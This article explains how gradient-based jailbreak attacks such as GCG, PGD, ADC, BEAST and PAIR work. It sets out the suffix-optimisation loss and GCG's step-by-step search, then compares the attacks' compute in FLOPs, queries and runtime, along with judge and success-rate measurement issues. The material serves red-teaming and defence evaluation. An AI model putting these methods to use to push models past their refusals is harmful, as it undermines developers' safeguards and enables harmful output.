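# Attack success rate and runtime in gradient-based jailbreak methods: comparing attacks at equal compute

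## How a gradient-based jailbreak attack works

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but a gradient-based attack uses a numerical search to write them. A program adds a short piece of text, called the suffix, to the end of a request the model refuses, then changes the suffix step by step until the model becomes likely to answer. Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a reply that counts as harmful compliance. The search may run for ten seconds or more than an hour on a single request, and longer searches usually succeed more often, so a success rate means little without knowing how much compute the attack used.

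### Tokens, refusals and access to the weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

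A model trained only on large amounts of text will produce a lot of harmful material on request. Developers therefore train it further, using examples and human or automated ratings, until a refusal is its most probable reply to a harmful request. This refusal training lowers the probability of a compliant answer but not to zero, so an attack can try to raise it again.

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change some score of the output. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but only the developer can do it with a closed model. An outsider may still optimise a suffix on public models and then try it on the closed one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with several suffixes in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language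 Models*. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the suffixes worked, and reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

Much of the demand for these attacks comes from people who want models to resist them. Companies attack their own models before release to find and fix weaknesses. In *HarmBench*, a standard test set for such attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out that human testers alone cannot cover the range of situations a model might encounter. Defences also need testing. *Claudini* (2026), which used AI agents to invent new attack algorithms, restates the field's long-held rule that researchers should test a defence against attacks built for it, because a fixed list of old attacks overstates its strength.

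Developers can also train a model against an attack while the attack runs, but this takes a lot of computing time. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to attack one request on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training method keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and runs five more attack steps on eight of them in each round of training, so that no attack has to start from scratch. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat.

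### The loss

The search needs a number to push down. Almost every attack of this kind fixes a target text, a short affirmative opening for the reply, and tries to make the model likely to begin with it. Write $r$ for the request together with the chat formatting around it, $s$ for the suffix, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target text. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target text given the request and suffix:

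$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid r, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Suppose a target text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole text then has probability 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin its response with the target text.

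Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of an answer and leaving the rest free. A harmful request has many possible answers, so forcing one particular wording makes the search harder. They also wanted a single suffix that would work on many requests, and a full answer fits only one. Targeting the first token alone fails because the search could produce that token by getting the model to drop the request and agree to something harmless. The target text therefore repeats the request in affirmative form, in the hope that a model that has begun this way will continue.

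The loss is only a proxy for success, so lowering it may not make an attack more successful. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four public models and tested it on others at intervals, the success rate on the others rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the four levelled off at a low value. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit in which people labelled 6,642 replies to attacks, found no clear tendency for replies to become more harmful as optimisation went on. People labelled only replies that an automatic classifier had already flagged as harmful, so the labels cannot show how many refusals the later steps turned into compliance. The finding does suggest that the loss is a poor guide to how harmful a successful reply will be.

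### One step of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, is the reference point for nearly all later work. It adds a 20-token suffix to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ possible suffixes, and even changing one token at a time leaves 600,000 possible swaps at each step. Ideally, each step would run the model on all 600,000 and keep the best. GCG approximates this search as follows.

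1. Run the model once forward on the request, suffix and target text to get the loss, and once backward to get gradients. The backward pass yields, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token went into that position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. Over 20 positions that makes 5,120 swaps.
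3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist. Each gives a candidate, a copy of the suffix with one token changed.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate to compute its exact loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The exact scoring in the last item is needed because the gradient estimates are rough. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing one token with another is a discrete jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and chooses among them by computing the actual loss. It compares the 512 candidates only with one another, not with the suffix they came from, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

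Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with these 2023 settings, which meant 256,000 candidate scorings for one request. The gradients add little compute. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the backward pass as equal to one forward pass, which makes 514 passes a step and 257,000 in all. (The paper prints this total as $2.57 \times 10^6$, ten times too high. Its claim that its own attack uses 93% as much compute as GCG is correct only with $2.57 \times 10^5$.) Reducing GCG's compute therefore requires scoring fewer candidates or using less compute to score each one.

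Zou and colleagues also optimise one suffix for many requests at once. Each step must then score every candidate on every request in the training set, so with 25 requests a step can take 12,800 scorings instead of 512. The finished suffix can be applied to new requests without further search. On 100 requests not used in the search, such a suffix succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack's compute per request therefore depends on how many requests the suffix is used on.

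### Scoring a text and producing one

A quarter of a million runs of a large model is feasible because each run only has to score candidates, which takes much less computation than generating a reply. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) explains that one forward pass over a sequence of $L$ tokens returns $L$ rows of next-token scores, one for each position. Because the target text is known in advance, the attack can put all of it into the input and read off the probability of every target token from a single pass. It can also process many candidates in the same pass, as far as memory allows.

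Generating a reply takes one pass per token, because each token must be chosen before the model can compute the distribution for the next. HarmBench fixes replies at 512 tokens, so each reply takes 512 passes. Each pass can need little computation, since the results for earlier tokens can stay in memory, but none can start before the previous one ends.

GCG can therefore complete a run by scoring alone and needs to generate a reply only to check whether the attack has worked. Some researchers generate a single reply after the last step. Ehghaghi and colleagues generate and judge a reply at every step and stop at the first success, which takes more compute per step and gives the attack more chances to be counted as a success.

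The same distinction complicates comparisons stated in "queries". A GCG run may need just one query if a query is a request sent to the target model for a reply, but it needs 256,000 if every scoring counts. Geisler and colleagues are counting scorings when they write of more than 100,000 model calls for attacks of this type, as are Hu and colleagues when they write of hundreds of thousands of queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits another attack, PAIR, with succeeding within twenty queries and calls this a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG. PAIR's twenty queries are full replies, so the ratio compares two different kinds of work.

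### Other families of attack

*Claudini* counts more than thirty descendants of GCG. Many keep the loop above and change how it picks or filters candidates. Other attacks use the same loss but search differently, and some don't use the loss at all. The relevant difference for counting compute is how much work each attack does per step.

Continuous relaxation temporarily lets each position hold a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary instead of one token, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights. Converting the blends back to real tokens is difficult, because rounding a blend to its heaviest token can undo the progress made. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Geisler and colleagues pushes the weights towards a few tokens after each update, rounds them, scores the rounded version and keeps the best one so far. Hu and colleagues' attack, ADC, allows fewer tokens in a blend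 as the model correctly predicts more of the target text. Each step takes little compute, and the attacks run many of them. ADC allows 5,000 steps from each of 16 starting points. On one A100, PGD ran 28.2 steps a second against GCG's 0.3, although the PGD figure spreads the time over 25 requests attacked in parallel. Comparing these two at 500 steps each would therefore be uninformative, because GCG would use far more compute.

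Gradient-free search uses the same loss but no backward pass. The simplest version, random search, changes tokens at random and keeps changes that lower the loss. BEAST, which Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) presented in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, builds the suffix from left to right. At each step, it keeps several partial suffixes, samples several candidates for the next token of each from the model's next-token probabilities, scores all the extensions and keeps the best few. The number of steps equals the length of the suffix, so it is known in advance. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses the procedure for a different purpose, notes that the forward pass that scores a partial suffix also gives the probabilities for its next token, so sampling needs no extra pass.

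The remaining families never score a target text. In PAIR, a second language model, the attacker, reads the target model's last reply and rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, and the exchange repeats. Fixed-template attacks are simpler. The program puts the request inside a prewritten template and the target model replies once, so an attack with eight templates ends after eight replies. Best-of-N sampling repeatedly scrambles the characters of a request at random and sends the result, up to 10,000 times per request in the runs behind *A Coin Flip for Safety*. All of these attacks work without the target model's weights, and they use nearly all their compute to generate text.

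| Attack | Forward passes that score the target text, per step | Backward passes per step | Replies generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023 settings) | 513 | 1 | none needed |
| PGD, ADC (per starting point) | 2 | 1 | none needed |
| BEAST | partial suffixes × extensions of each | 0 | none needed |
| PAIR | 0 | 0 | one by the attacker model, one by the target |
| Fixed template, Best-of-N | 0 | 0 | one by the target |

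The table leaves out the judge, which every attack needs at some point and which may itself be a large model.

### Success rate and judge

Let $P_1,\dots,P_N$ be the test requests and $R_i$ the reply that the attack obtained for request $P_i$. A judge $J$ is a rule or model that looks at a reply and a request and returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i)$$

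The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes, the rate is the share of requests on which the attacker got what they wanted, however many attempts each one took. The share of attempts that succeed is usually much smaller.

Early judges checked replies against a list of phrases typical of refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty such phrases. This test wrongly counts gibberish as a success and a compliant answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues showed that, with this kind of matching, changing how much of the reply is generated can also change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They instead trained a language model as the judge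 and instructed it to look for an attempt at the harmful task, whether or not the content would work in practice.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and scored the same attack with two judges. The attack success rate was 93.3% when they matched refusal phrases and 62.6% when they used GPT-4o.

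Differences in the number of attempts also distort comparisons of ASR. The formula does not show this number, because $R_i$ can be the only reply the attack requested or the best of hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat that gave GCG an ASR of 0.31 and a rival method 0.89. The GCG figure came from one reply per request, generated after 500 steps. The rival method drew 392 replies per request under varied sampling settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge. If the model gives a harmful reply to a request 1% of the time, 392 draws will include at least one harmful reply with probability 0.98. The two ASRs measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which method is stronger.

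Papers report GCG's attack success rate (ASR) at very different compute budgets. Zou and colleagues' 2023 figure of 56% on individual requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat rests on 500 steps and up to 256,000 candidate scorings per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues run GCG for at most ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 scorings, a two-hundredth of that maximum. They list the resulting ASR beside that of a template attack limited to ten replies. The mismatch in compute is larger between Zou and colleagues' figure and a more recent template result. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 62% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single hand-written template, using one reply per request. These two results also come from different models and judges, though both are labelled "ASR".

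## Counting an attack's cost in floating-point operations

A GCG run uses most of its compute to score candidates, while a template attack uses its compute to generate replies, so comparing them requires a unit that covers both kinds of work. The usual choice is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOPs in a run measures how much arithmetic the attack needed, regardless of the machine. (In hardware specifications, FLOPS means operations per second.) Researchers usually estimate FLOPs from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, rather than counting them directly.

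### The standard estimate

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights, also called parameters. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. In each of these products, every entry of the matrix multiplies one number, and the result goes into a running sum. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts two FLOPs per parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, a forward pass costs

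$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs to process 100 tokens. The estimate is the same whether the model scores 100 tokens in a single pass or generates them one at a time.

The backward pass costs more. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked out the ratio layer by layer in 2021. For each matrix, training requires two products in the backward pass: one carries the gradient back to the layer's input, and the other gives the gradient of the weights themselves. Each costs about as much as the forward product, so

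$$C_{\text{bwd}} \approx 4NL$$

Hobbhahn and Sevilla found that the ratio of floating-point operations in the backward pass to those in the forward pass can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the network's depth, the type of layer and the batch size. The ratio is close to 2:1 for deep networks trained on large batches. Epoch AI also measured the ratio with profiling software and, after correcting errors in how the software counted backward passes, found that 2:1 was the most likely value.

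A jailbreak attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs the gradient with respect to the input but not the weights. The backward pass can therefore skip one of the two matrix products that training requires, which leaves about $2NL$ floating-point operations. Papers on jailbreaks often use the training figure of $4NL$ anyway. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) do so in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, and *Claudini* follows them.

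### What the estimate leaves out

The formula $2NL$ covers only the arithmetic that involves parameters. In each layer, a step called attention also compares every token with the tokens before it and combines information from them. That step has no parameters of its own, and its cost per token grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that jailbreak researchers usually cite for the estimate, gives the forward cost per token as roughly

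$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

where $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of the list that represents each token. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. With 100 tokens of context, attention adds only 0.2% to the cost. With 2,000 tokens it adds about 4%, and it matches the parameter term at around 50,000 tokens. Leaving it out is harmless for a short suffix on a short request but not for attacks that fill the context with long documents.

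The matrices that handle the vocabulary need separate treatment. At the input, the model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, which takes no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies the final list by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which takes $2\,n_{\text{vocab}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ FLOPs per token. Kaplan and colleagues leave both matrices out of $N$. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the output term back, because ignoring it biases estimates for small models. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32,000 vocabulary entries, the output matrix holds less than 2% of the parameters. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which have 50,277 entries, the two vocabulary matrices together hold between 15% and 67%. In a model with half a billion parameters, 150,000 vocabulary entries and lists of 900 numbers, the output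 matrix holds 135 million parameters, so a count that leaves it out misses more than a quarter of the arithmetic.

Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which Boreiko and colleagues use as the attacker model in PAIR, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token. For such a model, $N$ should be the number of parameters used per token. Using all 47 billion for Mixtral would overstate the operation count by a factor of about 3.6.

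Finally, $2NL$ assumes that the model processes each token once. During generation, this is true only if the software keeps a KV cache, the stored attention keys and values of earlier tokens. Without the cache, the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token. For a 100-token prompt and a 250-token reply, it would process about 56,000 tokens instead of 350. Generation software almost always keeps the cache, so the assumption is safe for replies, but it is less safe for candidate scoring, where only some programs reuse stored results.

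### The cost of one step

Ehghaghi and colleagues build a cost for each attack from the forward-pass estimate. In one step of a template attack, the target model generates a reply and a judge model evaluates it:

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the parameter counts of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the reply and $L_J$ the length of the judge's input. PAIR adds the cost of its attacker model. With $N_A$ for that model's parameter count and $L_A$ for the tokens it processes, the cost becomes

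$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

GCG has no attacker model, but it scores candidates and computes a gradient. Let $B$ be the number of candidates, $L_{\text{opt}}$ the length of the request plus suffix, and $\beta$ the cost of the gradient measured in forward passes. Then

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (B + \beta)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

Ehghaghi and colleagues use 128 candidates and set $\beta = 3$. They count the backward pass as two forward passes and add 50% for GCG's other work, such as ranking possible swaps at every position. The formula has no separate term for the forward pass that must precede the backward pass. Counting that forward pass instead of the other work would also give three, assuming the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute.

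The formulas leave out two smaller items. $L_{\text{gen}}$ includes only the reply, so the operations the target model uses to process its prompt are not counted. Counting a 100-token prompt would add 40% to the floating-point operations for a 250-token reply. $L_{\text{opt}}$ leaves out the target text, which is only a few tokens long in these experiments.

The table below applies the formulas to a target with 7 billion parameters. The token counts are close to the averages that Ehghaghi and colleagues give: 100 for the request and suffix, 250 for the reply and 2,000 for the judge's input. The judge has 8 billion parameters and PAIR's attacker model has 7 billion, as in their experiments. The figure of 500 tokens for the attacker model is an assumption.

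| Cost of one step, in trillions of FLOPs | Template attack | PAIR | GCG, 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidates | 0 | 0 | 179.2 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Target's reply | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attacker model | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| **Total without the judge** | 3.5 | 10.5 | 186.9 |
| Judge | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| **Total with the judge** | 35.5 | 42.5 | 218.9 |

One GCG step uses as many floating-point operations as 53 template steps if we exclude the judge, and as many as six if we include it, because the judge accounts for nine-tenths of the template attack's total.

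The judge probably used fewer FLOPs in these experiments than the table suggests. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that, on the smallest model they test, the template attack reached a 50% success rate at an average of 8.2 trillion FLOPs, which would be impossible if a single call to the judge took 32 trillion. They also cut the request and reply to 2,500 characters in total before judging, which leaves perhaps 600 tokens of English. A judge input of about 500 tokens would take 8 trillion FLOPs and fit the reported total. With that figure, a GCG step uses about 17 times as many FLOPs as a template step.

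### A full GCG run

Candidate scoring and the gradient together cost about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per step with 128 candidates, and scoring makes up 98% of that. At GCG's 2023 settings, with the same 7-billion-parameter model and 100-token text, a full run of 500 steps with 512 candidates costs

$$500 \times (512 + 3) \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

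This is the number of floating-point operations the model would use to process about 26 million tokens. It is an upper limit because many programs stop early. For example, Boreiko and colleagues used the same settings but ended a run once the loss fell to 0.05.

Halving the number of candidates from 512 to 256 removes 256 of the 515 forward-pass equivalents in each step, or just under 50%. Removing the gradient instead would save three, or 0.6%, and would leave GCG without its shortlist of swaps. Starting from 128 candidates, the same two changes save 49% and 2%. However, the best of 256 candidates will usually lower the loss by less than the best of 512, so the attack may need more steps, which would reduce the saving over a full run.

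Compute also rises in proportion to the length of the text, so step counts are misleading when comparing attacks across tasks. *Claudini* compares attacks on an artificial task in which a 15-token suffix has to make the model produce ten random tokens, with a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs. If chat formatting adds no tokens, each candidate is 25 tokens long, and a 500-step GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model uses $9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, just within that budget. With a 100-token text, the same budget would run out after about 140 steps.

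### How much the conventions matter

Papers that report FLOPs do not all count the same things. Some of these differences barely change GCG's total but can reverse its ranking against another attack.

Counting the backward pass as three forward passes instead of two adds 0.8% to the operation count of a GCG step with 128 candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the effect of such a change at 1% for large models and 5% for models with half a billion parameters, but the 5% figure does not follow from their formula. The formula multiplies both the candidate term and the gradient term by the target model's size, so the change stays below 1% at any size.

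How one counts a backward pass matters a great deal for continuous relaxation attacks such as PGD and ADC. A step of ADC takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so counting the backward pass as three forward passes instead of two raises the step's compute from four forward-pass equivalents to five, or by 25%. Hu and colleagues report that ADC uses 93% as much compute as GCG, but they count a backward pass as one forward pass. At the usual ratio of 2:1, ADC's 80,000 steps need 320,000 forward-pass equivalents and a GCG run needs 257,500, so ADC uses 24% more compute than GCG instead of 7% less. Hu and colleagues' convention is arguably better here because an attack does not need the gradients of the weights, but it is accurate only if the program skips computing them.

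GCG's FLOP count depends heavily on whether it includes cached tokens. All candidates in a run begin with the same chat formatting and request, so software can process that part once and cache the results. If 60 of the 100 tokens come before the suffix, counting only the tokens processed for each candidate reduces the optimisation's FLOPs by 60%. Boreiko and colleagues used caching to speed up one of their attacks, a random search over suffixes, but in a comparison of filters they give its FLOPs without caching. Those figures therefore overstate the arithmetic the machine did.

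*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) counts only the tokens that the attack adds. It compares GCG with an attack that optimises an image, which the model turns into 1,024 tokens. Both attacks take about 100 steps to succeed. The paper counts 20 tokens for each GCG candidate and finds that the image attack needs about a third of GCG's compute. It also lists ten times too many tokens for GCG's backward passes, but this changes the total by only about 5%. The model must also process the request and the target text with every candidate. If these come to 80 tokens and are not cached, GCG's compute rises fivefold and the image attack's by less than a tenth, so the image attack needs about a twelfth of GCG's compute. Including these tokens widens the ratio between the two attacks by a factor of more than four, but the image attack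 needs less compute under either count.

The judge accounts for a large share of the compute in attacks that otherwise need little. In the table above, it adds 17% to the compute of a GCG step and multiplies that of a template step by ten. Boreiko and colleagues count the judge's compute when the attack itself uses a judge, as PAIR does to decide whether to continue. *Claudini* removes judges from the attacks it compares, so it has no judge compute to count. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a judge call at every step of every attack, since the judge's verdict determines when the attack stops.

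Boreiko and colleagues' rule is the easiest to defend. If researchers use a judge only to score finished attacks, its floating-point operations belong to the evaluation. They count toward the attack when the attacker needs a verdict to decide whether to continue, though someone attacking a single request could read the replies instead.

An attack's average FLOPs also depends on whether failed runs are counted. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), which tests an attack that steers a model's internal computation, averages over successful runs. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests using $10^{15}$ FLOPs each, and uses $4 \times 10^{15}$ on each of the others before stopping. The average over successes is $10^{15}$, but the total compute is $5 \times 10^{15}$ per success. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead average over all requests, including those where the attack failed.

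### Target models of different sizes

Since $N$ multiplies every target-model term, the same attack takes ten times as many FLOPs on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion-parameter one. A fixed number of FLOPs therefore allows fewer steps on the larger model. Researchers can give the attack the same number of steps on both models by matching FLOPs per parameter instead of total FLOPs. Dividing $2NL$ by $N$ leaves $2L$, so this means matching the number of tokens the target processes.

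*Claudini* uses both approaches. In its tests on two sizes of a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, the budget is $10^{17}$ FLOPs for the 8-billion-parameter version and $10^{18}$ for the 70-billion one. These budgets cover about 6.3 million and 7.1 million tokens, so the attacks get nearly equal numbers of steps. In its random-token task, every model gets $10^{17}$ FLOPs, so Gemma-2-2B can process 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemma-7B, going by their nominal sizes. GCG ended with an average loss of 1.78 on the smaller model and 5.04 on the larger. Some of that gap may come from the extra steps, so it is not a reliable measure of how much harder the larger model is to attack.

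A fixed total represents an attacker with limited hardware, and it gives a model credit for needing more compute to run. Matching per parameter assumes that the attacker's compute budget grows with the size of the target model. It suits a comparison of how well two models' training resists attack, because a model gets no credit for size alone. The difference between the two approaches can be large. Ehghaghi and colleagues find that GCG needs 20 times as many FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model as on a half-billion-parameter one, and the larger $N$ in the formula accounts for up to a factor of 14 of this.

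Per-parameter matching works poorly when an attack uses other models of fixed size. For example, one step of PAIR with a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, excluding the judge, takes 10.5 trillion FLOPs against a 7-billion-parameter target, or 1,500 per target parameter. Against a half-billion-parameter target, it takes 7.25 trillion, or 14,500 per target parameter. The per-parameter figure rises almost tenfold, although the attack is the same and its total FLOPs have fallen. Only the target's FLOPs should be divided by the target's size, and those of the attacker model and the judge should be totaled separately.

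### The case for and against FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for FLOPs by analogy with cryptography, which measures a system's strength by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. A FLOP count does not change with a faster processor or better software. Unlike a count of steps or queries, it also measures gradients, candidate scoring, attacker models and replies in the same unit.

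FLOPs can also show differences between defences that ASR misses. Boreiko and colleagues tested filters that block prompts with very unusual wording. One filter looks up how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary text. Another uses the target model to calculate how probable the text is. They adapted a random-search attack to each filter and ran it on 50 requests against Llama 2 7B. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests in both cases, but it used a median of $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs with the lookup filter and $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ with the model-based one. The model-based filter requires more compute because the attacker has to run the model on every suffix it tries. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra compute gives a false sense of security, because an evaluation with a small compute budget would make the model-based filter look stronger than it is.

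The main objection to counting FLOPs is that attackers don't pay for them directly. An attacker who rents processors pays by the hour, and one who uses a commercial model pays by the token and risks losing the account. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that energy, time and money can each be calculated by multiplying FLOPs by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so ranking attacks by FLOPs also ranks them by the other three. This holds only if the factor is the same for both attacks, and it often is not, because generating a reply uses a processor much less efficiently than scoring a batch of candidates. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate may not reflect memory, delay or how well the work can run in parallel. The estimate also leaves out any work done before the attack, such as preparing prompts.

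He and colleagues object instead that outsiders do not know the size of most closed models, so they cannot calculate the target's FLOPs. Even where they can, attacks that use equal FLOPs may differ greatly in how much they expose to the provider. In the example above, leaving out the judge, one GCG step uses enough FLOPs to generate 53 template replies. GCG can do its scoring on the attacker's own copy of an open model, where no provider sees it, but against a commercial service the template attack would send 53 harmful requests through systems that limit usage and look for abuse. He and colleagues therefore count calls to the target and list calls to the attacker model separately. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also counts queries to the target, and lowers a successful attack's score by up to a fifth if it needed many of them.

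Both objections are strongest for closed models, where access to the target may be scarcer than computing power. Gradient-based attacks run on models whose size is public and on hardware the attacker controls, so FLOPs are a better measure for them than for black-box attacks. But a single total is still hard to reuse, because readers may want to leave out the judge or count the backward pass differently. If a paper lists the number of forward passes, backward passes and generated tokens for each model, along with the text lengths, anyone can recalculate the total under a different convention.

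## What wall-clock time and query counts measure

Two attacks with the same FLOP total can take very different times to run. Wall-clock time, the time that elapses on a stated machine, depends on how much of the machine's arithmetic capacity an attack uses. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the choice of processor, code and batching can change wall-clock time "by orders of magnitude". Query counts don't depend on hardware, but researchers use "query" for several kinds of work.

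### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A graphics processor (GPU) fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a program takes. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* defines a program's arithmetic intensity as the number of operations it performs per byte of memory it accesses. A program is compute-bound, or limited by arithmetic, if its intensity is above the GPU's ratio of peak arithmetic speed to memory speed. Below that ratio, the program is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives.

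An H100, a data-centre GPU, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read about $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second, or about 300 operations for each byte read. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To generate one token, the GPU reads every weight and performs two operations on it. Each weight is two bytes, so this is one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives one to two operations per byte as the usual range for generation. Reading the weights takes 4.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds, so a 250-token reply takes at least 1.1 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* does the same calculation for 80 gigabytes of weights on an H100 and gets 24 milliseconds per token.

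Unlike generating a reply, scoring candidates lets the GPU use each weight it fetches for many tokens. A batch of 512 candidates of 100 tokens each contains 51,200 tokens, so the GPU performs about 51,200 operations per byte of weights. Scoring the batch requires $7.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, which takes 0.7 seconds at the H100's peak speed and 1.4 seconds at half that speed. One GCG step at the 2023 settings therefore takes about as long as generating one reply, although it uses some 200 times as many FLOPs.

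Published timings are consistent with this. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that a 500-step GCG run took 1.8 hours on an A100, the H100's predecessor. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a set of 100 test requests with shared evaluation code, reports that such a run on the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna uses 17 million tokens. That is $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, so GCG ran at about a fifth of the A100's peak. Generating one reply at a time with the same model could reach at most 0.6% of that peak.

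This division has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a hardware design study, found that processing a very short text of around 64 tokens is sensitive to memory speed, and that generation is sensitive to arithmetic speed when the batch is large. On the H100 figures above, scoring one 100-token candidate would be memory-bound, but scoring four together would not.

### What changes the time but not the FLOPs

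Batch size has the largest effect, and it favours attacks that generate text. If a researcher runs a template attack on 100 requests and generates all the replies together, the GPU uses each weight it reads for 100 tokens. That is below the 300 at which arithmetic, rather than memory reads, limits speed, so the 100 replies take little longer than one, although reading the KV caches adds some time. The time per request falls almost a hundredfold, while the FLOPs per request stay the same. GCG gains much less from attacking several requests at once, because evaluating its candidates already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

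The running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report are consistent with the program generating replies in batches. On one GPU, up to ten steps on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour for the template attack and PAIR, and between three and ten hours for GCG, depending on the model. The longest GCG time was ten times the longest time for the other two attacks. By the paper's formulas and average text lengths, a GCG step on the largest models tested uses six or seven times as many FLOPs as a template step, or more if the judge read shorter texts. If the program had generated replies one at a time, the gap in running time would have been much smaller than the gap in FLOPs. The comparison is rough because the ranges cover models of several sizes and each attack stopped at its first success.

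Memory capacity limits batch size. The GCG run that took 1.8 hours needed 72 gigabytes. On a GPU with less memory, the program would have to score its candidates in several smaller batches, and if these were very small, the work would become memory-bound.

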